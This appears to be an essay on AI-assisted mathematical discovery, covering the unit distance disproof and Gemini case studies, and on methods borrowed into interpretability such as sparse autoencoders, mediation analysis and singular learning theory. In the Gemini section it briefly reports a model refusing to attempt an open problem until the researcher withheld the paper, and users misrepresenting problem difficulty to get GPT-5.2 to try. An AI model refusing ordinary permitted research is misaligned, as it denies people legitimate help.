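1. Multiply t primes, each of size about T, and call the product m.
2. In a field of degree D, each prime splits into at most D factors, which form D/2 mirror-image pairs. Choosing one factor from every pair gives 2^(Dt/2) steps of length √m. (Rescaling the points later turns this length into 1.)
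3. The block of grid points must be wide enough for these steps, so it contains about n = (√m)^D = T^(Dt/2) points.
4. The number of pairs at the right distance is then about n × 2^(Dt/2) = n^(1 + log 2/log T).

The exponent no longer depends on the degree, only on the size of the primes. The bonus, log 2/log T, is 0.15 for primes near 100 and 0.075 for primes near 10,000. In a fixed field, getting more points means using more primes. The small ones run out, so T grows and the bonus shrinks to zero, as it does for Erdős's grid. But if the primes stay the same and the degree grows, the number of points grows and the bonus doesn't shrink.

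This count assumes that every choice of factors gives a number in the field. Whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, but larger fields can lack this property, and then many of the choices may be lost. Adding one square root after another to the field increases the loss per degree until a fixed set of primes can't make up for it. The model's proof, *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*, avoids this by using an infinite class field tower, a sequence of fields, each inside the next, that keeps the loss per degree below a fixed limit. Golod and Shafarevich showed in 1964 that infinite towers exist. The proof also requires the chosen primes to split completely in every field of the tower. With enough such primes, the gain exceeds the loss, and the number of unit distances is at least n^(1 + δ) for some fixed δ above zero.

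The nine mathematicians, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, simplified the proof. In their worked example, δ is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is tiny but enough to refute the conjecture. Will Sawin, one of the nine, raised it to 0.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), and by July the record was about 0.036. Tao also describes an intermediate construction, found with the help of Anthropic's Mythos model, that needs only square roots and no class field towers:

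| Construction | Number of primes | Degree of the field | Unit distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős | Grows | Fixed | n^(1 + c/log log n) |
| Mythos | Grows | Grows | n^(1 + c/log log log n) |
| OpenAI | Fixed | Grows | n^(1 + c) |

Tao can easily imagine someone finding the middle construction first and then improving it with towers. The two fields would then have seemed much closer.

### Why people had missed it

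Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website for Erdős's problems, thinks a human discoverer would have had to meet four conditions:

1. Spend a lot of time on the unit distance conjecture.
2. Seriously try to disprove it, although Erdős had often said that he believed it.
3. Think that other number fields were promising enough to explore at length.
4. Know class field theory well enough to see that existing results could supply the fields.

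Only the fourth is about knowing and recognizing the tools. The others concern how people spend their time and what they expect to work.

Number theorists had used class field towers for decades, and had already applied them to error-correcting codes and dense packings of spheres. But few people knew both the tools and the problem. Among the nine commentators, Melanie Matchett Wood and Arul Shankar, both number theorists, had never heard of the problem. Tim Gowers had thought about it a little, but writes that he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the disproof in detail. This is the situation the breadth view describes, and a model that has read both literatures doesn't have this difficulty.

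Jacob Tsimerman did have both in mind. At a colleague's suggestion, he had briefly looked for a counterexample using number fields of bounded degree. He thought of letting the degree grow, but found this "a very scary dynamic" that often fails. There are many ways to set up such a construction, and it is hard to keep an intuition for how the quantities trade off. He gave up without making progress. So at least one person knew the tools and noticed roughly the right approach, but judged that it wasn't worth the time.

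Sawin explains why this judgement was reasonable. The natural first step is to replace the Gaussian integers with another fixed field and see whether the bound improves. It doesn't, because the degree cancels. Slightly better bounds at higher degrees would have given people a reason to try a sequence of fields, but the benefit appears only when the degree goes to infinity.

Experience discouraged people from the approach that worked. Erdős's opinion and decades of failure to beat his grid made a counterexample look unlikely, and number theorists knew that constructions with growing degree tend to go wrong. This counts somewhat against the recognition view, which holds that familiarity with a problem helps people see what fits. But the same instincts probably save mathematicians a great deal of time on other problems. Wood warns that a single success doesn't show how often AI's claimed proofs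 have been wrong.

Wood also thinks that a similar group of experts, assembled a month earlier to look for a counterexample, would have found one in the time it took to read the model's solution. Nobody had a reason to assemble such a group. She is judging with hindsight, and her hypothetical group would already know to look for a counterexample, which is useful information.

To measure how much such information helps, Gowers suggests rating a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For this proof, the first hint might be to look for a counterexample, and the second to generalize the best known construction. With Sawin's help, he adds a third, which is to try number fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. More hints might be needed, but Gowers suspects that the full series is fairly short.

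This matters for the trial view because a system without k yes-or-no hints can instead try all 2^k combinations of answers. If the hints amount to 10 such choices, it needs at most 1,024 attempts, but if they amount to 30, it may need about a billion. Gowers thinks the model had an advantage on this kind of problem because it had encyclopaedic knowledge and could spend time on statements that seemed unlikely to be true. He also expected AI to soon solve problems where its success would be harder to explain away.

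The model's recorded reasoning gives some support to all three views. According to Shankar, the model spent most of it trying to build a counterexample. It went quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics, and when it reached the crucial one, it worked towards the proof quite methodically. At one point it considered that the enormous degree of some constructions might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". The trial view recommends trying many ideas, but the model also had to recognize which one deserved a long effort. Shankar attributes its success to some combination of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a predisposition towards constructions, but the record doesn't show how much each contributed. Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* reports that OpenAI published only a rewritten summary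 of the reasoning, so outsiders can't count the dead ends.

The evidence for persistence is better. According to an OpenAI chart described by Understanding AI, the model solved the problem only about half the time even with the largest computing budget. Soon after the announcement, the mathematician Xiao Ma found that GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, could also disprove the conjecture after a small hint. GPT-5.5 evidently had the necessary knowledge but needed a hint to use it, much like the students in the radiation experiments.

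The main obstacle seems to have been that few people put serious effort into an approach that looked unpromising. Few had noticed the connection either, mostly because so few worked in both fields. A later result fits this explanation. Bloom, Sawin and two colleagues used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, on sums and products of sets of real numbers. Bloom had already thought about that problem a good deal, and he told New Scientist that people try harder once they know something might be possible.

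### Theorems that Gemini suggested

The model worked alone on the unit distance problem. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) collects case studies in which researchers often steered Google's models, which makes it easier to tell the researchers' contributions from the models'.

One case concerns Steiner trees, the shortest networks that connect a set of points when one may add extra junctions. Take a graph, a set of nodes with links between some of them, and turn each link into a point in high-dimensional space, with a 1 in the coordinates of its two nodes and 0 everywhere else. The conjecture was that, among graphs with the same number of links, the star has the shortest network. (In a star, every link meets at one central node.)

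The short proof represents a graph's links as points, √2 apart if the links share a node and 2 apart if they don't. The star's points are all √2 apart because its links all share a node. Mapping another graph's points one to one onto the star's therefore never increases a distance. By the Kirszbraun extension theorem, this map extends to the whole space, still without increasing any distance. Applying the extended map to the other graph's shortest network, including its junctions, gives a network for the star that is no longer than the original.

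An internal Google model, given the paper that contained the conjecture, suggested the Kirszbraun theorem but dropped the idea because the theorem's own proof isn't elementary, although nobody had asked for an elementary proof. Karthik C. S., the researcher on this problem, knew similar theorems from other work but hadn't seen the connection. He took the conjecture to a public version of Gemini, which refused to attempt an open problem until he removed the paper and gave it only the statement and definitions. It then produced an informal version of the key step, and completed the proof after he showed it the first model's abandoned idea.

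The refusal resembles the mathematicians' reluctance to look for a counterexample. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, had the same trouble with GPT-5.2. It made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they presented the problems as easier than they were. Models apparently pick up some of the discouragement in their training text, along with the methods.

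Another case involved Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A researcher saw that a recent algorithm would carry over to a new setting if a certain geometric claim were true. The claim concerns many unit vectors in a space of fixed dimension, no two of them pointing in nearly opposite directions. A random split through the origin divides the space in half, and each vector counts as +1 on one side and −1 on the other. The claim is that, for every such set of vectors, the total varies substantially from one random split to another.

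Gemini proved that it does, using tools that researchers in this area rarely use. It replaced the list of vectors with a probability distribution over a sphere and showed that some distribution gives the least possible variance. If that variance were zero, the distribution would have to be symmetric, by the Stone-Weierstrass theorem on approximating functions by polynomials. A symmetric distribution contains exactly opposite vectors, which are excluded by assumption. The first version had gaps, and the researcher couldn't fully check it because his only formal training in analysis was an undergraduate course almost twenty years earlier. He asked the model for a reference for each step, looked up the references and gave them back to it, and it then wrote a proof he could follow. The model supplied the theorem from a distant field, but only after the researcher had found an algorithm in a nearby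 field and reduced the work of adapting it to one precise question.

A third case suggests that broad reading does not ensure knowledge of what others have done. Gemini improved a lower bound on the number of perfect matchings (ways of pairing up all the nodes along links) in certain graphs, partly by using an approximation from statistical physics. Its proof relied on a paper by Leonid Gurvits. After the work appeared online, Gurvits pointed out that he had already improved the same bound in other papers, which both the model and the researcher had missed.

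Woodruff and colleagues write that several of their successes came from a single prompt, but that many needed people to break problems down and redirect the model. They chose cases that worked, so their collection can't show how often a suggested theorem turns out to be useless.

### Targets that someone has to measure

OpenAI argues that the abilities behind its proof, such as connecting distant ideas and keeping a long argument coherent, will also be useful in biology, physics and AI research. This is plausible for noticing methods to borrow and for persisting with a long argument. The ability to judge whether a method fits a problem is harder to transfer, because a mathematical problem comes with a full description of what the method must fit.

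To use the Kirszbraun theorem, one only has to check that no distance increases, and the definitions give every distance exactly. Mathematicians can also work out on paper where a borrowed method will probably fail. Sawin did this for the problem of finding the fewest different distances n points can have, which is related to the unit distance problem. A natural approach to both problems uses number fields, but each useful prime helps much less with Sawin's problem than with unit distances, while the losses are about as large.

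A trained neural network is also fully specified in one sense, since researchers can read every parameter and record every activation. But a borrowed method may need relations among parts that nobody has identified yet. For example, researchers had to examine the modular-addition network to establish that it used Fourier transforms. The relations may also hold for most inputs but not all. A theorem gives no guarantee if one of its conditions is only roughly true, so an experimenter has to measure how much the exceptions matter.

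Persistence is less useful when failure is hard to detect. A bad proof has a faulty step that somebody can find, but an interpretability method that doesn't fit the problem may not fail in any obvious way, so a persistent agent could spend its time elaborating a bad match. Experience with the target field is therefore more valuable here than it was in the unit distance problem, even if that experience sometimes leads researchers to reject a good idea.

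The evidence from AI proofs applies almost directly to interpretability problems that are already mathematical, such as proving when a method will recover the true components of artificial data. For most other interpretability problems, the Max-Cut case is a better guide. Gemini could find a theorem from a distant field because the researcher had given it an exact question about vectors, whereas an interpretability agent would often have to run experiments before it could state its question that precisely.

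## Sparse coding in interpretability: one borrowed method followed to the present

Sparse coding is probably the largest import in interpretability. Researchers adopted it widely only after experiments had turned a vague puzzle about neurons into a fairly exact question about vectors. They then connected that question to sparse coding within months, but they still disagree about how well the method fits.

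### The method in its source fields

Many cells in the primary visual cortex respond to an edge or bar at a particular place, angle and scale. Olshausen and Field (1996) offered an explanation in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*. They assumed that any small image patch is a sum of patterns, each multiplied by a coefficient. Their program searched for a set of patterns that could rebuild every patch accurately, using only a few patterns for each.

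They first tried it on artificial images made from known components, and it recovered the components. Then they gave it 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of the American northwest. After about 400,000 patches, the program had settled on 192 patterns, most of them small edges much like the ones the cells respond to. Principal component analysis, an older method, had produced patterns that spread across the whole patch and mostly did not resemble anything in the cortex. A second paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997), concentrated on the case of more patterns than the data have dimensions.

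Signal processing has a related technique called compressed sensing. Suppose a signal consists of n numbers, and an instrument records only m mixtures of them, where m is much smaller than n. Many different signals would give the same recording, so in general nobody can work backwards to the right one. But if only k of the numbers are non-zero, and the mixtures are spread out enough, it is usually possible to recover the signal when

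m ≥ C · k ln(n/k)

where C is a constant that depends on the details.

### Superposition

Interpretability researchers would like each artificial neuron to represent one thing. Some do, but many respond to several unrelated things, especially in language models. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied superposition as a possible reason in *Toy Models of Superposition*. In superposition, a network represents more features (roughly, properties of the input) than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap.

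"Toy Models of Superposition" describes tiny networks trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, and their directions formed a pentagon.

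The pentagon shows why features have to be sparse for this to work. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so a feature with strength 1 makes each of its neighbours appear to have strength cos 72°, or 0.31. A threshold can remove that much interference. But if two features that aren't neighbours are both active at strength 1, their directions add up to exactly what the feature between them would produce alone at strength 0.62, and the activation doesn't show which of the two happened. This ambiguity is tolerable only if features are rarely active together.

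Activations with more dimensions can represent far more features. Compressed sensing gives a rough estimate of how many dimensions are needed, if each dimension is treated as a mixture of the network's features. The number is proportional to k ln(n/k), where n is the number of features and k is the number active at a time. With 16,384 features and 20 active, this is 20 × ln 819, or about 134. A few hundred dimensions could therefore be enough, depending on the constant, and BERT, an early language model, has 768.

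This count assumes that whoever decodes the activation already knows the direction of every feature. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) explains that this is unrealistic for a neural network, where researchers can record the activations but don't know the directions. Sparse coding can learn the features' directions and strengths together.

### From image patches to activations

A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation x as Df. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and f lists the features' strengths, nearly all of them zero. In the original version, training minimizes

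‖x − Df‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the strengths multiplied by a constant λ, which pushes most of the strengths to zero. Older sparse coding methods solve a separate optimization problem for every x to find f, which is too slow for a language model's activations. The autoencoder instead computes f in one step, as ReLU(Wx + b), where W and b are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

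The penalty also shrinks the strengths that remain. For example, if the right strength is 2 and the loss is (2 − f)² + f, the loss is lowest at f = 1.5. Several later versions avoid this. TopK, for instance, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths for each input.

| Sparse coding of images (source) | Sparse autoencoder (target) |
|---|---|
| Patch of 256 pixels | Activation of hundreds or thousands of numbers |
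| Pattern, such as a small edge | Direction that stands for a feature |
| Coefficient of a pattern | Strength of a feature |
| Few patterns per patch | Few features per word in context |
| Measured responses of cells in the cortex | No counterpart |

The difference in the last row has caused much of the trouble since. Olshausen and Field could compare their patterns with what physiologists had measured in animals, but nobody has an independent list of a language model's features to compare results with.

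The method has three main validity conditions:

- **Linearity:** an activation is close to a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by a strength.
- **Sparsity:** only a few features are active for any one input.
- **Stability:** training again on the same activations, from a different random start, gives the same features. If two runs disagree, they can't both have found the network's own set.

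### Who made the connection

The method reached language through word vectors, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. Studies from 2015, 2018 and 2019 broke these vectors into sparse sums. In one example, the vector for "apple" is 0.16 times a "fruit" direction plus 0.22 times a "mobile and IT" direction, plus smaller or vaguer parts.

In March 2021, Yun, Chen and colleagues cited those studies in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* and did the same for BERT. Olshausen was one of the four authors. They wanted an alternative to probes rather than an explanation of superposition. Probes are simple classifiers that researchers train to detect a chosen property in a model's activations, so they can find only what somebody has thought to look for. One of the directions the team found responded to "left" in the sense of "departed". Its strength alone separated the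 verb from other uses of the word about as well as a version of BERT trained for the task (F1 scores, which combine two kinds of accuracy, were 96.5% and 96.3%). Another direction responded to unit conversions such as "56 inches (140 cm)", which they hadn't expected.

The adoption lag was 25 years, from 1996 to 2021. The transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, was not introduced until 2017, so for most of that time there was nothing to apply the method to. Counting from the 2018 release of BERT, a transformer, the lag was under three years.

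The work that made the method popular started from superposition. Elhage and colleagues pointed out the parallel with compressed sensing, and one of the ways they suggested for dealing with superposition was to find a set of more directions than dimensions. Three months later, in December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. (Conjecture is an AI company in London.) They explained how they had got there:

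1. Anthropic's results suggested that networks use superposition.
2. Most familiar methods find at most as many directions as there are dimensions, so they needed one that finds more.
3. Superposition works only if features are sparse.
4. Sparsity pointed to sparse coding, and they cited Olshausen and Field.

They built artificial activations from known directions, with twice as many directions as dimensions. To their "slight surprise", a very simple autoencoder recovered the directions, even when its dictionary was up to eight times too large. The results on a small language model were unclear.

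According to *Replication Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models*, Trenton Bricken at Anthropic soon reproduced the result on artificial data. In autumn 2023, two groups reported success on real language models. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) described their work, which Sharkey supervised, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. The other group, an Anthropic team that included Bricken, trained dictionaries of up to about 131,000 features on the 512 neurons of a one-layer model. By mid-2024, Anthropic had applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI had applied it to GPT-4.

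### Reading or experiments

Both routes depended on reading. Yun and colleagues extended published work on word vectors, with help from someone who had spent decades on the source method. The Conjecture team knew the literature on sparse coding.

Experiments led to a description of the network as mixing many sparse features into fewer dimensions, which is almost a statement of the sparse coding problem. The observation that neurons respond to unrelated things doesn't suggest any particular method. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) similarly describes safety researchers importing compressed sensing and dictionary learning as part of exploring superposition.

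This supports the recognition view's claim that somebody has to work out which relations hold in the target, but not the further claim that the person who finds the method needs hands-on familiarity. The Conjecture team started from Anthropic's written description of its experiments, and that was enough. The experiments also confirmed an existing idea more than they produced a new one. Elhage and colleagues say that earlier papers had speculated about superposition, and they designed their toy networks to see whether it could happen.

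Noticing the match doesn't seem to have been hard once the description existed. Sharkey later estimated that the Conjecture post had brought progress forward by 0.1 to 4 months, which implies that somebody else would soon have done the same. Neuroscientists at Harvard came to sparse autoencoders separately. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes using them on biological neurons that also respond to several things at once. One example splits the activity of dopamine neurons into responses to an event's value and to how much the event stands out. Ba says this work came before the method became popular for language models.

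There is also some support for the breadth view. A well-read system could have proposed sparse coding for BERT as soon as BERT came out, because the word-vector studies of 2015 and 2018 were already public. That would have saved more than two years on the first route. But the proposal might not have persuaded many people to use the method without the argument from superposition, which gave them a reason to expect it to work.

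### Whether features are stable, linear and sparse

Researchers noticed the match between sparse coding and interpretability within three months and have spent about four years judging it, whereas people in the psychology experiments judged a match more easily than they noticed one.

The stability of the learned features was in doubt from the start. The Conjecture team reasoned that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one, so dictionaries of different sizes should agree when they have found the true features. They did agree on artificial data, but on the language model they often contained quite different features. The team suspected noise or too little training, and Sharkey's later comments still favored more training.

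Better training has not solved the problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that often fewer than half of the features stay the same when training starts from different random numbers. Common features with a clear meaning are fairly stable, but rare ones vary a lot. Mathematicians have shown that dictionary learning can recover the true directions if they are nearly perpendicular, but a language model's features probably overlap too much for that.

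Dictionary size also changes which features an autoencoder finds. A feature for "bank" in a small dictionary may split into "investment bank" and "river bank" in a larger one. This could be harmless if it only adds detail. A more serious problem is absorption, where a specific feature takes over part of a general feature's direction. A feature that seems to mean "starts with S" may then fail to activate on "short" because that word has its own feature. Anyone who used the general feature as a detector would miss such cases without knowing it.

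Many features are linear, but not all. For example, the network that learned modular addition represents numbers as positions on circles, and a circle needs two dimensions. An autoencoder can still approximate a circle with many directions, but the simple structure is then hard to see in its list of features.

Sparsity is hard to check because researchers partly choose it. They commonly set a TopK autoencoder to keep between 32 and 150 features per input, and it keeps that number whether or not the network's own representation is sparse. Superposition in large language models also remains a hypothesis. Neurons can respond to unrelated things even when a network has enough neurons for all its features, and dictionary learning can find meaningful directions without superposition.

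### Comparisons with random networks and random directions

A method that finds a network's learned features should give worse results on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In many settings, these autoencoders scored about as well on reconstruction and interpretability as those for trained models. One likely reason is that even a random network gives different words different activations, so a direction can respond consistently to one word and get a sensible label.

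Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, the feature directions stayed at random values throughout training. In another, the part that decides when a feature is active stayed random. In a third, the directions could move, but only a limited distance from their random starting points. These are the results the researchers highlight:

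| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in activations reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a known concept from individual features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third version, which accounts for much of this similarity, limits the directions only loosely. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which still allows a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction. Autoencoders with completely fixed directions reproduced only 0.58 of the variation and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing, so training the directions does help. But on concept detection, fixed random directions sometimes equalled trained ones (0.70 each at one setting), perhaps because a few of 73,728 directions will match almost any concept by chance. Scores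 like these can't establish that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

Korznikov and colleagues also repeated the kind of test that had encouraged the Conjecture team, but with 32 known features per dimension instead of two. Their data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them, while three other leading designs recovered almost none. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them the most common features. All four still reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data.

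By the compressed-sensing count, this was a demanding test, since 20 × ln 160 is about 101 and the activations had only 100 dimensions. TopK still succeeded when the features were equally common, so the information was recoverable at least in that case. The real model has 2,304 dimensions, well above the count of about 980 for its autoencoders, which had 73,728 features with 160 active. The loss of rare features matters especially for safety research, because a model may seldom use the features that researchers most want to find.

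### Comparisons with simpler tools

Researchers who already know what they are looking for can search for it without learning a dictionary. They can train a probe, or use the difference between the average activations for two kinds of text as a direction. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies and found that how well sparse autoencoders compare with other methods often depends on how strong the alternative is. Some studies report that classifiers built on sparse autoencoders beat those built on raw activations. In another study, much of that advantage disappeared when the researchers used a better classifier on the raw activations.

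In a test of making a model answer in a chosen language, simple differences between raw activations scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while the same procedure with autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two used different layers of the model, so the autoencoder features may not explain the whole gap. Simpler tools also did better in the *Pando* experiments.

### Where the method still earns its place

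Defenders of sparse autoencoders can accept most of these results. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate the method, not the method as a whole, and Heap and colleagues call the usual scores useful but insufficient. The failures also vary between designs, as the TopK result shows, so some may be fixable.

The strongest case for the method is exploration. A probe for unit conversions would have worked on BERT, but nobody would have thought to train one. Barez and colleagues recommend sparse autoencoders for finding out what a model represents, and probes or other supervised methods for a concept that researchers have already chosen. They advise treating a dictionary as one workable approximation among several. A feature is then a hypothesis. Researchers can test it by suppressing the feature and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as expected,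 and a false lead costs them one experiment. (Such a test isn't conclusive either. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case where an edit changed a model's answer through a route that the model did not normally use.)

Some practical uses don't require the features to be the network's own. One system in the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues removes features associated with particular languages from the numerical representations of documents, so that a search can match texts by meaning across languages. Removing these features is useful if it improves the search, whether or not they are the network's own.

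However, Elhage and colleagues had hoped to list every feature in a model, because a complete list could help show that the model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. An approximate dictionary that misses rare features can't support that kind of claim. Sharkey also points out that the directions an autoencoder can separate needn't be the units the network computes with. He thinks the features are probably too fine-grained. So the method fits well enough to suggest hypotheses, but so far not to rule anything out.

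Researchers have also begun to change the models they study to meet the method's conditions. Barez and colleagues describe a 2026 project that further trained a language model together with its autoencoder while keeping the feature directions nearly perpendicular, which makes the features easier to recover reliably. Option traders similarly brought prices closer to the pricing formula by trading on it. But the features recovered this way belong to the retrained model, so they help explain a deployed system only if the developer deploys that version.

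## How long other borrowed methods took to reach interpretability

Sparse coding took 25 years to get from image patches to BERT, but BERT was less than three years old by then. A method's gross lag runs from its publication in its source field to its first use in interpretability, while its net lag starts only once a suitable target exists. Karl Pearson, for example, published principal component analysis in 1901. Barez and colleagues mention that Jeffrey Elman applied it in 1991 to a type of network he had introduced in 1990, which makes the gross lag 90 years and the net lag one year.

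A long net lag is the more interesting kind, because it means the method and a place to use it both existed, but nobody put them together. Four other borrowed methods show how long that can take, and in two of these cases the people involved have described what happened.

### Causal mediation analysis

Suppose a drug gives some patients a headache, so they take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. How much of the drug's effect comes through the aspirin? Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, worked out a general way to define this in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a 2001 paper that went online in 2013. Let Z₀ be the amount of aspirin a patient would take without the drug and Z₁ the amount with it. If Y is the outcome, then

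direct effect = average of Y(drug, Z₀) − Y(no drug, Z₀)

indirect effect = average of Y(no drug, Z₁) − Y(no drug, Z₀)

The indirect effect concerns patients who don't get the drug but take as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. To measure this effect directly, doctors would have to observe the same patients with and without the drug, which is rarely possible.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treated a neuron as the mediator, the role aspirin has in the earlier example. After the words "The nurse said that", the language model GPT-2 gave "she" a 22.4% probability of coming next and "he" 3.1%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. To find out how much of this change goes through one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the sentence, set the neuron to the value it has for "man", and measured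 how far the ratio moved. They did the same with attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words. In a small version of GPT-2, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing them all.

| Medicine (source) | Language model (target) |
|---|---|
| Patient | Sentence |
| Giving the drug | Replacing "nurse" with "man" |
| Aspirin | Neuron or attention head |
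| Health outcome | Ratio of "he" to "she" |

The method fits networks better than patients because researchers can run a model on the same sentence as often as they like, with any change. This removes the main obstacle to measuring indirect effects.

The gross lag for mediation analysis was 19 years, and the net lag was about two, since transformer language models date from 2018. The start and end dates are both approximate, because Pearl built on 1992 work by two epidemiologists, and Vig and colleagues mention that Zhao and Hastie had used mediation analysis on simpler models in 2019.

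Interpretability researchers now call the basic operation activation patching. One form of it, causal tracing, later led some of them to wrong conclusions. In *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) credit Vig's team and another group with first using activation patching on neural networks, both in 2020. They note that a popular guide for newcomers had credited a 2022 paper.

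The team had experience of both fields. Yonatan Belinkov's doctoral thesis analysed the internal representations of language networks, according to his page at the Technion. Daniel Nevo is a statistician who works on causal inference in medicine and whose curriculum vitae (2023) lists a postdoctoral position in biostatistics and epidemiology at Harvard from 2015 to 2018. Jesse Vig had already identified one of the important attention heads from pictures of its attention. In their introduction, the team argue for the match without explaining how any of them noticed it.

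### Representational similarity analysis

This method comes from neuroscience, and it tests whether a network represents pictures in the same way as a region of the brain. Nobody can pair up brain cells with artificial neurons, so the method compares responses to pairs of pictures instead. For example, a researcher shows 50 pictures to both systems, records the activity, and calculates for each system how much the responses differ for each of the 1,225 possible pairs. If the same pairs get similar responses in both systems, the two lists of differences will correlate.

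Recorded brain activity corresponds to a network's activations. The two need little in common, because the method requires only a list of numbers for each picture.

The dates for this method are less certain than for the others. Neuroscientists usually date it to 2008, and by 2014 they were using it to compare deep vision networks with the brain, mainly to explain the brain. For work on explaining networks, Saphra and Wiegreffe list similarity methods from 2017 onwards, which gives a gross lag of about nine years. But they trace these methods to the study of word vectors, and some of the work on their list, including Saphra's own, came from people who studied language. Those researchers may have developed a similar tool independently, in which case this example is weak evidence about borrowing.

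### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory uses algebraic geometry to study statistical models in which many different parameters produce the same behaviour. Slides by Gietelink Oldenziel, a researcher who had a part in two of these imports, give an example small enough to work through by hand. It is a network with two parameters:

y = a · tanh(bx)

If either a or b is zero, the output is zero. So if the correct output is always zero, the best parameters form a cross, the lines a = 0 and b = 0. Standard statistical theory assumes instead that there is one best point, at the bottom of a bowl.

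This changes how many parameter values are nearly right. Close to the centre of the cross, the error is roughly proportional to a²b². Among values of a and b between −1 and 1, those with a²b² below 0.0001 cover an area of about 0.22. With a bowl-shaped error of a² + b², the area is only 0.0003, about 700 times smaller. As the permitted error ε shrinks, the area shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ, which the theory calls the learning coefficient, is 1 for the bowl and ½ for the cross. A low λ means a solution is simpler than its number of parameters suggests. Bayesian learning, which weighs parameters by how well they explain the data, favours such simple solutions, but may move to a more complicated and more accurate one as data accumulate.

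The researchers who brought the theory to interpretability matched these moves with the stages a network goes through in training. They measure λ during training and look for changes that mark the appearance of new structure. The method's validity depends mainly on whether ordinary training behaves enough like Bayesian learning for the theory's predictions to apply.

*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2009 book by Sumio Watanabe for singular learning theory. The plan to use the theory in interpretability dates from mid-2023, a gross lag of 14 years. That June, one of the few people outside Japan with a doctorate on the subject announced a two-week meeting. *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023* (Lin, 2023) describes the meeting as an introduction to a promising approach to AI alignment.

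The starting date for the net lag is hard to choose. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), an episode of a podcast about AI safety research, Murfet, a mathematician, says that neural networks were one of Watanabe's original reasons for developing the theory. On that account, the theory already applied to neural networks when the book came out, and it took 14 years for somebody to use it to study what large networks learn.

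Murfet was an algebraic geometer who had followed deep learning from a distance. He opened Watanabe's book, thought it "can't possibly be true", and put it away. He went back to it later, when he wanted a mathematical way into deep learning. Gietelink Oldenziel then wrote to ask what the theory could do for AI alignment. Murfet missed the first email, and when he replied, he said he didn't think it was useful, because the parts of the alignment literature he understood seemed too far from statistics. He changed his mind after reading more about alignment and thinking about how structure develops in networks, by analogy with developmental biology.

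### Computational mechanics

Computational mechanics is a branch of physics that studies what you have to remember about the past to predict the future as well as possible. Its basic rule is to treat two histories as the same if they lead to the same predictions.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses the simple example of a machine that prints 0, then 1, then a random 0 or 1, and repeats. An observer who starts at an unknown point in the cycle gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3. If the first digit the observer sees is 1, it may be the fixed 1 (probability 1/3) or a random digit that happened to be 1 (1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6). Rescaled to sum to 1, these probabilities become 2/3 that a random digit comes next and 1/3 that the fixed 0 does. If another 1 appears, it can't be the fixed 0, so the observer knows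 exactly where the machine is in its cycle.

In general, if η is the list of probabilities and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the chances of printing x and moving from one position to another, the new list is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

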